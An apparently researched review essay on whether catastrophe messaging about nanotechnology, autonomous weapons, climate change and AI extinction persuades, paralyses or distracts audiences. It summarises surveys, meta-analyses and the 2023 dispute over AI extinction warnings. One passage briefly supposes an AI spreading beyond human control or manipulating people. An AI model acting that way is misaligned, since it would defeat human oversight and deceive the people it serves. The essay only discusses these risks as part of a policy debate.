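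In 2009, Kahan and colleagues published a survey experiment in *Nature Nanotechnology* that tested how information about nanotechnology affects people's views of it. The researchers chose which members of a diverse sample of about 1,800 Americans would read about the technology's possible risks and benefits (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2009). Among those who did not read this information, people with different values judged nanotechnology much alike. Among those who did, people with individualist values, who tend to favour commerce, leaned towards thinking it safe, while people with egalitarian values, who tend to distrust commerce, leaned towards thinking it dangerous.

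Kahan calls the cause cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's values. Suppose two neighbours read the same page, which has one sentence about new cancer treatments and another about toxic particles. One distrusts large companies and readily believes the sentence about particles, because it fits what she thinks companies do. The other runs a business, finds the treatments more convincing and assumes that somebody will deal with the particles. They now disagree more than before, although both have learned the same facts.

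The response to *The Day After* was somewhat similar. Overpeck describes a television news programme that followed two families, one in favour of deterrence and the other in favour of a nuclear freeze. Both thought the film argued against deterrence, but the first family called it propaganda, while the second hoped it would shake people out of their complacency. Two families are too few to prove anything, but they reacted as Kahan would have expected.

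An extinction warning could similarly split its readers over biased hiring software, and the average effect would hide the split, much as it did in Singh and Swanson's study of climate policy. To detect such a split, researchers have to ask about values or politics before people read the warning, then compare its effects across groups. They also need a larger sample, because each group contains only some of the participants.

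Kahan's experiment did not test distraction. The text covered both benefits and risks, whereas an extinction warning covers one enormous risk. The study also compared judgments of nanotechnology as a whole, so it doesn't show how worry about inhaled particles changed in either camp. Extinction warnings about AI might not split people along the same lines, because people who admire business would hear some of them from the heads of AI companies.

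### Killer robots and science fiction

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision, so research on them is closer to AI. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and critics accuse the campaigners of using films like *The Terminator* to frighten people. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this through the polling company YouGov and reported the result on the blog Duck of Minerva. She asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines choose targets, using the term "autonomous weapons" for half of them and "killer robots" for the other half.

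The wording made almost no difference. Most respondents opposed the weapons either way, and nearly 40% strongly opposed them. With 500 people per wording, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 6 percentage points, so Carpenter's test rules out a large effect but not a small one.

Carpenter and Kevin Young then looked at science fiction more broadly, in a paper that appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. Their own summary is on the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, several of which featured killer robots. A random half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and the other half answered it afterwards, so that only the first group had the films fresh in mind. The researchers also compared the "killer robots" label with neutral wording. The label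 had no significant effect on opposition to the weapons, and neither did the reminder of the films. (The label result repeats an earlier analysis, possibly of the same survey, so it may not count as a second piece of evidence.)

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they answered the film questions first. The overall link is a correlation, and people who watch many films about robots may also differ from others in age, politics or how much they think about machines. The order of the questions was random, so the extra opposition among fans who answered the film questions first is better evidence of an effect. But it appeared only in a small subgroup, where chance findings are more common.

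Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans oppose these weapons mainly because of legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears in their own words. Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't really establish it. A reminder of *The Terminator* might have no effect on someone who has known about the film for thirty years, even if it had shaped that person's view from the start.

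Opinion could still change. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, found in his own experiment that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary, as he explains in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). Calling them "killer robots" did not change people's minds, perhaps because it only renamed something they already disliked, while a reason to want the weapons told them something new.

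A list of film titles is a very mild catastrophe message. People who read such a list, or the phrase "killer robots", aren't told that machines will destroy humanity. If a label doesn't affect them, several paragraphs by a scientist who believes extinction is possible still might.

Young and Carpenter measured opposition to autonomous weapons, but not worry about each of the ordinary harms they might cause. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later survey experiment on killer robots, separately examines the objections that the machines are prone to accidents, that nobody is clearly responsible for what they do, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. If Young and Carpenter had asked about accidents and responsibility after the film questions, their experiment would have been an early test of the distraction hypothesis.

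Carpenter did notice that the phrase "killer robots" seemed to influence media coverage of the campaign, though she didn't measure this in the survey. People who worked on the issue told her that the phrase's main purpose had always been to attract the media. If she is right, the phrase affected the public agenda but barely changed respondents' opinions.

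## Doom messages about climate change, 2004 to 2024

Researchers have had far more chances to test doom messages about climate change than about nuclear war or nanotechnology. Much of this work bears on a dispute among scientists and campaigners over whether such messages spur people to act or demoralise them into doing nothing.

### Threat first, then efficacy

Both sides can find support in the theory of fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade by describing a threat. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, now one of the most widely used accounts of how people respond to such messages.

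Suppose a woman who lives near a river reads that floods are becoming more common. She first judges the threat, meaning how bad a flood would be and how likely it is to reach her house. If she thinks her street is too high up to flood, she forgets the article. If she is worried, she then judges efficacy, meaning whether sandbags would keep the water out (response efficacy) and whether she could lay enough of them in time (self-efficacy).

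If she thinks so, she buys sandbags, which Witte calls danger control. If not, she is still frightened but cannot make herself safer, so she deals with the fear instead. She may avoid the news or decide that the forecasters are exaggerating, which Witte calls fear control. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, an experiment on alcohol warnings, links fear control to reactance, in which people resist a message because they feel pushed.

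Doom messages about climate change do little to convince readers that they can act effectively against the threat. Insulating one loft will not save the ice sheets, so response efficacy (whether an action would reduce the threat) depends on what millions of other people and their governments do. The 2023 statement on extinction by AI has the same weakness, because it calls for treating the risk as a global priority but gives ordinary readers nothing to do.

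### What 248 samples show about fear appeals

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled 248 samples from earlier studies, with 27,372 people in total. In each sample, one group received a fear appeal and a comparison group received a milder message or none. The researchers examined whether attitudes, intentions and behaviour had moved in the direction the message recommended.

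The messages had an average persuasive effect of 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, that is a shift of about 0.6 points. The effect on fear was much larger, at a full standard deviation in the 71 samples where researchers measured it.

Messages with a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. This supports a weak version of Witte's idea, that fear works better with efficacy. It counts against the strong version, that fear without efficacy backfires, because 0.21 is still positive.

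Part of that gap may arise because the experiments also asked people to do different things. The effect was 0.43 for one-off actions, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for repeated ones, such as exercising. Experiments that directly varied efficacy are more convincing. In one by Wong and Cappella, the threat had essentially no effect on the intentions of 277 people in a low-efficacy condition (−0.01), but a large effect on those of 278 people in a high-efficacy condition (0.81).

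Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there are no identifiable circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. That is a little too strong. For messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, the average effect was −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18, so a backfire is possible but not established. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute in which opponents argue that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases.

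A doom message differs from a milder warning mainly in how frightening it is. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared high with moderate fear in 21 samples and found a difference in effect of −0.05. They suggest that more fear has no additional effect beyond a certain point. But the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so extra fear could still help or hurt by nearly as much as the average fear appeal helps.

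Many of these experiments concerned dangers to the reader's own health or safety, such as smoking or breast cancer, and most measured the outcome on the same day. Addressing climate change requires collective action over decades. *Climate Catastrophe*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, applied Witte's model to climate change by giving people a high-fear or low-fear message about climate impacts, with or without a message about efficacy. The level of fear had no overall effect on what people intended to do. The efficacy message made them more willing to take collective action, such as protesting or signing petitions, but did not significantly change their intentions to do things like saving energy at home.

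### Filmgoers in Norwich

In the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, the Gulf Stream shuts down and the northern hemisphere freezes almost at once. In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) studied the film's effects on cinema-goers in Norwich, England. Three hundred people who had just bought tickets answered a questionnaire before the film and a nearly identical one straight after it. Some joined focus groups a month later.

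Viewers left the cinema more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks. This looks more like spillover than a finite pool of worry, although a general rise in anxiety would have the same result. But viewers thought it less likely that climate change would cause extreme events.

Worry and judgments of likelihood moved in opposite directions here. Lowe and colleagues report that viewers had trouble separating the science from the fiction. A plausible explanation is that watching ice engulf the Statue of Liberty made abrupt climate change seem like something that happens only in films, even though the film also reminded people that they cared about the climate.

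Many viewers said they were strongly motivated to act, but people lacked information about what they could do. In Witte's terms, the film conveyed a threat but gave viewers no sense of efficacy.

News events, a problem for studies of *The Day After*, could hardly have changed people's answers in the couple of hours between questionnaires. But there was no comparison group that saw a different film. People who answer the same questions twice in an evening may also guess what the researchers are interested in. The team tried to prevent this by also asking about AIDS, terrorism and poverty, and by not mentioning that they came from a climate research centre.

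Scientists and politicians also used the film to draw attention to climate change. Al Gore called it an opportunity to talk about the real science. *Cinematic Arguments* (2006) describes the paradox of promoting a scientific argument with an obviously fictional film. This tactic could get the public discussing climate change even if the film left its viewers more doubtful about extreme events.

### Two endings and a just world

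Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that dire messages make some people deny climate change. Their paper, *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), starts from the idea that many people believe the world is basically fair. A catastrophe that kills innocent people, including children who have caused no emissions, contradicts that belief, and people can protect the belief by deciding that the catastrophe isn't real.

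In the first experiment, participants rated statements such as "I believe that, by and large, people get what they deserve", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. They then read a news article that began with facts from the UN's climate panel. Half read an ending about the apocalyptic consequences of warming, and the other half read one about possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions.

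According to Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*, people who read an apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith that science could solve it.

The two endings differ in more than doom, because only the hopeful one tells readers that something can be done. Witte's model, which doesn't involve beliefs about justice, would predict much the same result. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed an article with both the apocalypse and the solutions, and another with neither.

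The second experiment tested the role of justice more directly. Feinberg and Willer had 45 people unscramble sentences. Half got sentences like "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest got sentences like "Often, justice will not prevail", as Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes. Everyone then answered questions about how sceptical they were of climate change. People primed to see the world as just were more sceptical, which supported the theory.

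That experiment varied people's beliefs about justice rather than how dire the message was, so it can't show that doom messages cause denial. It also had only 22 or 23 people in each group. At that size, a difference normally has to be at least about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance, which is twice the average effect of a fear appeal. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it, so the experiment is weak support for this popular claim.

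### A doom text in 63 countries

The closest thing to a large retest came more than a decade later, when Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each person received one intervention at random or, in the control group, read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Each group had roughly 5,000 people.

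One of the eleven was a text in a style the researchers call "doom and gloom". It warned that readers who worried about polar bears and melting glaciers were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Participants rated their emotions before and after reading it.

Vlasceanu and colleagues measured four outcomes:

| Outcome | How they measured it | Doom text compared with the control group |
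|---|---|---|
| Belief | Four statements, rated from 0 to 100 | No discernible average fall; any rise was at most 2.3 points |
| Policy support | Nine policies, rated from 0 to 100 | No discernible average fall; any rise was at most 2.6 points |
| Sharing | Willingness to post a climate tip on social media | Up 12.1 percentage points |
| Tree planting | Pages of a dull task completed, from 0 to 8, with a real tree planted for each | Fewer pages |

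The upper limits for belief and policy support are the largest effects that any intervention had on those outcomes. Making climate change feel close to home raised belief the most, and having people write a letter to a child who would read it decades later raised policy support the most. The doom text had the largest effect on sharing, with a range of plausible values from 9.8 to 14.6 points.

### Does doom paralyse people?

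These results suggest that doom messages motivate people, but mainly to do things that take almost no effort. They give little support to the claim that the messages paralyse people.

Feinberg and Willer's theory most clearly predicts that doom messages reduce belief in climate change, and that prediction did badly. Average belief was about 86 out of 100, which left little room for a rise but plenty for a fall. About 5,000 people read the doom text, so a substantial fall would have been hard to miss. This suggests that doom messages don't make the public at large more sceptical. It doesn't refute the theory, because the effect could be confined to people who believe strongly in a just world, and the researchers didn't ask about that belief.

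The doom text lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was between 0 and about 65. This cut-off is approximate because Vlasceanu and colleagues had to estimate initial beliefs from answers people gave after reading the text.

The people who reacted this way were doubters, which is unexpected if the paralysis claim is right. People have to believe in a disaster before they can despair over it, so paralysis should mostly affect believers. A doubter who reads about unimaginable terrors and then turns against carbon taxes is more likely to be resisting the message, perhaps because it sounds like manipulation. This is still bad news for campaigners trying to win over sceptics, and it doesn't show in the average across all readers.

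The effect on sharing is the best evidence that doom messages motivate people. It appeared even among people who generally doubted climate change. Participants agreed to post a tip that cutting meat and dairy from two meals out of three could reduce food emissions by 60%, so fear did not stop them from sharing a solution. Still, agreeing to post something takes only a few seconds, and the sharing figure leaves out the third of participants who didn't use social media.

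Tree planting took more effort. For each tree, participants had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. People who had read the doom text planted fewer trees. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that planting a tree may have seemed futile to them next to such a vast problem, which would be paralysis in the campaigners' sense.

But participants' limited time explains the results better than despair does. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest to complete. Writing to a future child reduced tree planting too, although it produced the largest gain in policy support. Tree planting also fell after people read a flier that invited them to work together on climate change and answered fifteen questions about it. The flier was cheerful, so it seems more likely that the questions used up participants' patience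 than that the message caused despair.

When the researchers adjusted for the time each intervention took, five of the eleven appeared to increase tree planting. The doom text was not one of them, and some of the negative effects remained, so it may have slightly discouraged planting. The adjustment is rough because people choose how long to spend on a text, and slow readers may differ from those who skim.

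Participants who read the doom text also rated how scared and how helpless they felt before and after reading it. Comparing those ratings with later tree planting would test the paralysis claim more directly, but the paper's main results cover only the four outcomes in the table.

Intentions fall between sharing and tree planting, and the evidence on them is thin. The Norwich filmgoers said they felt motivated, while in the Wellington experiment a more frightening message made no overall difference. Neither result suggests that doom messages paralyse people. Like doom messages, telling people their carbon footprint failed to change their behaviour in another large comparison, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, although environmental agencies widely promote the practice.

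Experts' intuitions do little to settle the dispute. In a forecasting study linked to the 63-country test, academics predicted effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

### Present damage and future collapse

None of these studies measured concern about current climate damage separately from concern about a future collapse. They therefore can't show whether doom messages make people care less about present floods and heatwaves, as a climate version of the distraction hypothesis would predict.

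Lowe and colleagues came closest to testing this. They asked people to judge the likelihood of both abrupt climate change and the more gradual change that the UN's climate panel projects. But gradual warming is still mostly in the future, and these questions measured perceived likelihood, not concern.

In the 63-country test, the four statements about belief mixed present harms with future catastrophe. For example, a person could agree that climate change is a "global emergency" because of last year's wildfires or because they expect civilisation to collapse. The interventions separated the two more clearly. The one that made climate change feel close to home described recent disasters in the participant's own region, such as the North American heatwave of 2021, while the doom text described what might happen within a young adult's lifetime.

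Even a climate study that covered both present harms and future catastrophe would apply only partly to AI. Today's heatwaves and a future climate collapse have the same cause, and cutting emissions reduces both, so a person who fears one has good reason to fear the other. The link between a biased hiring tool and human extinction is much less obvious.

The doom text included its own distraction argument, the claim that the picture of rising seas and drowned cities had "blinded us to other threats", many of them closer and more catastrophic. About 5,000 people read a version of it, but the survey had no question on whether they now worried less about rising seas.

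## 2023: the charge that extinction warnings distract

In the spring of 2023, researchers and campaigners working on harms that AI was already causing began routinely responding to warnings of extinction from AI by calling them a distraction.

### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk, warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", a line that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote in their review of academic work on existential risk from AI. A week after the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, argued in *Time*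 for shutting down AI development altogether.

In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. More than 100 professors of AI also signed, according to *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023). In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament.

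### What the critics said

Critics were already complaining about distraction in March. Techdirt reports that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded to the pause letter by calling long-term concerns valid but "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". After Hinton spoke out, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise science fiction presented as science and to focus on today's problems.

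Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, was blunter. In June she called talk of extinction a "ghost story" that people were using "to hijack attention" from the problem that regulation needs to solve. *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) describes a speech she gave in Berlin that month. The harms she had in mind included bias, disinformation and software that scans people's phones to get around encryption. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said that the "sci-fi narrative" distracted from solvable problems that people could start working on immediately.

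The journal *Nature* took up the charge in a late June editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand and called such narratives fearmongering. The philosopher Huw Price quotes it in his reply, *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In October she said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She also objected to the idea that present harms are minor, arguing in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* that AI can already endanger lives without being superintelligent, for instance when a self-driving car fails to track a pedestrian.

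Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argued again in early 2024 that extinction warnings distract from present harms, in a Scientific American article titled *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples of these harms include wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They accuse company labs of publishing pseudoscience that draws regulators' attention to imaginary dangers.

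### Attention, laws, grants and profits

These critics agree that extinction warnings do harm, but not all describe the same harm. Raji and Narayanan focused on attention, as did BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), which argues that misinformation and threats to privacy look trifling beside the end of humanity, a contrast effect.

Whittaker, Hanna and Bender are mostly concerned with regulators. Hanna and Bender point to the voluntary promises about the most significant risks that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. They consider these promises toothless and think the wording hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones.

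Buolamwini's complaint is partly that foundations and governments might fund research on superintelligence with grants that would otherwise go to groups like hers. Budgets and grant records could show whether this happened, but only if researchers could estimate what those groups would have received without the warnings.

The *Nature* editorial adds that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". An essay reprinted by The Wire Science calls doomsaying "great marketing". Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement soon after suggesting that the company might leave Europe because of new rules there. Those rules covered present concerns, such as copyright, privacy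 and police use of AI.

Some critics also doubted that the signatories meant what they said. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the statement, argues that company heads who believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should close their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to the executives, but a weaker one to the professors, who didn't run data centres. An executive might also believe that the danger is real but some years away, or that a less careful rival would take over if his company stopped.

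People in the industry also made the distraction charge, which weakens the claim about profits. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate challenges. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of the public's time. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants companies to build AI as fast as they can, dismissed the warnings as unscientific and feared that regulation would protect a cartel of approved companies. Some companies may gain from extinction warnings and others from dismissing them, so who gains is not evidence of whether the warnings distract anyone.

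### The argument from finite attention

Most critics asserted that the warnings distract but did not explain how. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, did offer an explanation. All four are AI researchers, and one is a vice president at Google.

The essay starts from the premise that attention and resources are limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only some of the possible risks, and funders have to choose between projects. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to converge on a few subjects. If extinction becomes one of society's highest priorities, the essay argues, bias, privacy, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers will get less attention and money.

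Richards and colleagues also argue that a law meant to prevent catastrophe could worsen present problems. For example, a government might restrict the public release of AI models to prevent an AI from spreading beyond human control. The restriction could also make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and for small companies to compete with large ones. This could happen even if legislators had plenty of time for both kinds of risk.

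The argument reasonably assumes that attention is scarce. Sisco and colleagues' study of the pandemic, for example, found more evidence of a finite pool of attention than of a finite pool of worry. But attention to extinction by AI might replace attention to tax policy or football rather than to biased software. Richards and colleagues themselves expect some of it to come from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. They also concede that discussing rogue superintelligence could draw the public and policymakers to AI safety, which might help with present harms.

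The charge also depends on whether distraction means a smaller share of attention or a smaller amount. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 articles about AI a month, ten of them on bias. After an extinction warning, it runs 60, with 15 on bias. The share on bias has fallen from 50% to 25%, even though the newspaper now runs five more articles about it each month. Critics could still object if politicians set priorities by share of coverage.

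Richards and colleagues also argue that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Scarce resources alone can't justify this asymmetry, since an hour spent on biased software is also an hour not spent on superintelligence. The argument depends on their further claim that solving present problems would help prevent a catastrophe. For instance, teaching people to resist AI-assisted scams might protect them from manipulation by a superintelligence. But they accept that some research on existential risk, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, would probably bring benefits soon, which makes the asymmetry look doubtful.

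### Two philosophical replies

Price answers *Nature* with a rule of risk management he calls "big bang, low bar", under which the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Extinction would kill eight billion people. Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even at that level, a one-off risk to everyone alive would mean 800 expected deaths.

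Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be so terrible. An infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. Price accepts that tiny probabilities cause trouble for his rule, but says that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny. They therefore disagree mainly about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and neither essay gives an estimate.

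Price offers less on distraction itself. He asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and points out that today's decisions about technology can constrain later ones. He admits that time and money are limited, and thinks this is a reason to work on the risks together. This may be sensible advice, but it isn't evidence about what happened to regulators' time or to grants. His rule could also justify some distraction, because a small loss of attention to bias might be worth accepting for a lower chance of extinction.

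Swoboda and colleagues address the charge more directly. Their version rests on the premises that existential-risk talk affects investment, executives' influence, companies' public messages and new laws, and that these effects distract from addressing present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But the launch of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than the warnings, and may well have caused both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down.

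Swoboda and colleagues find less evidence for the other two effects. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased pictures from the company's image generator unacceptable, and Google took the feature offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The philosophers conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, though they accept that talk of extinction could cause some distraction.

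They make a good case that the critics haven't shown cause and effect. Their evidence that no distraction occurred is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples. Google had an obvious reason to fix an embarrassing product, whatever it told legislators about future risks. The Californian veto is also weak evidence, since a bill takes up legislators' time whether or not it becomes law. One of the philosophers also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their data on whether attention to present harms had fallen come from a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald.

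### Searches, followers and grants

Grunewald works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people who focus on existential risk than to those who focus on present harms. He complained that both sides were making confident claims without checking them. He looked at policy, web searches, Twitter followers and grants, and drew a comparison with environmentalism. He considers each kind of evidence weak on its own, but thinks that together they give some reason to doubt that the warnings had so far reduced attention to present harms or resources for addressing them.

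In policy, Grunewald's main example is President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, however, focused more on existential risk. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with related subjects, and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. Grunewald counts this as some evidence of crowding out, but weaker than the executive order's evidence against it, because international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers. The organisers had said that existing international processes and national governments could better handle present harms.

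For web searches he used Google data from January 2022 onwards and a simple causal model. General interest in AI can raise searches both for existential risk and for a topic such as algorithmic bias, so a plain correlation between the two would be misleading. The model therefore accounts for general interest. In its simplest form, it amounts to

interest in a topic = a + b × interest in existential risk + c × interest in AI + other causes

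The number b is the estimated effect of interest in existential risk. Grunewald measured everything in standard deviations, so a b of 0.3 means that a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk raises searches for the topic by 0.3. He calls an effect of that size relatively weak, about the same as moving from the 50th to the 62nd percentile. These are six of his 14 results:

| Search topic | Estimated effect (b) | 95% confidence interval | Change in searches after the warnings |
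|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Meredith Whittaker | +0.1 | −0.06 to 0.35 | +0.6 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

The last column compares searches after the warnings with searches between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings. Searches for copyright and AI ethics rose, but interest in existential risk may have kept them from rising further.

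Only four of the 14 intervals exclude zero. Two show gains, for a critic of the warnings and a campaign group, and two show losses, for the topics of copyright and AI ethics. In his summary, Grunewald makes an exception only for copyright, which he considers uninformative because so many copyright searches have nothing to do with AI. But AI ethics is much closer to the dispute, and its loss, though small, is the result in his data that best fits the distraction hypothesis.

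The model also assumes that the other causes of each kind of search are unrelated, which is unlikely. A Senate hearing that covered both extinction and bias would lead people to search for both, and in the model this could look like one interest causing the other. As a check, Grunewald tested whether interest in existential risk raised searches for people known for warning about it. It mostly did, with effects of 0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell and 0.1 for Yudkowsky. But the estimate for Bender, who rejects the warnings, was higher than either. Perhaps journalists writing about extinction quoted her as a critic, or the model isn't very reliable. Grunewald himself says the model is inaccurate and probably leaves out some common causes.

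The follower counts have a similar weakness. Critics of AI seemed to gain Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender. This suggests that the dispute made them better known, but it doesn't show that their new followers became more concerned about biased software.

In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

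These figures make a sudden collapse in funding implausible. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some decisions may have begun before the warnings. The data also come mainly from two foundations and a few recipients, and the grants might have grown even more without the warnings. Grunewald accepts that a moderate or slower loss is possible.

Grunewald's comparison with environmentalism adds little, as he more or less admits. Defenders of extinction warnings sometimes ask why nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald thinks this may be because very few environmentalists care only about present damage, whereas many critics of AI do. He also suggests that climate change may have drawn attention away from air pollution, which contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide. He mentions an expert who doubts this, because rich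 countries got air pollution under control before they took up climate change, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution.

Grunewald has come to think that the dispute over distraction is not very important, and that both sides should argue about the size of the risks instead. Any attention to extinction is wasted if the chance of it is negligible, but if the chance is one in ten, drawing some attention away from bias may be justified. Agreeing on the odds would therefore help settle whether distraction is acceptable, though people would still have to find out whether the warnings cause it.

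## The first tests of AI extinction messages, 2023

Critics of extinction warnings, and most people who issued them, assumed that the warnings affect the public, but hardly anyone had checked. In April, Kyriacos (2023) asked an online forum, *Who is testing AI Safety public outreach messaging?* The only person who answered named the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that wants the public to know more about threats to humanity's survival.

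### Before and after an article or a video

In the group's first study, Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about extinction by AI. The videos included a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race, a "last warning" from Elon Musk and a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie. The articles came from Vox, Salon, the Washington Post, CNBC and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

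For the main measure, participants twice named three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years, starting with the most probable. The researchers counted someone as more aware if they listed AI only the second time, or ranked it higher than before. Awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century also rose, from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised this estimate by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

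Hawking's fame may not explain why the CNN segment did unusually well. A reader of the study pointed out that most of the segment is an interview with a documentary maker, James Barrat. A CNBC article that was mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. It also asked people to rate their concern about existential risk from AI from 0 to 10, a more direct measure of worry than an estimate or a list.

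| Item | Share who became more aware | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI from "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
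| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

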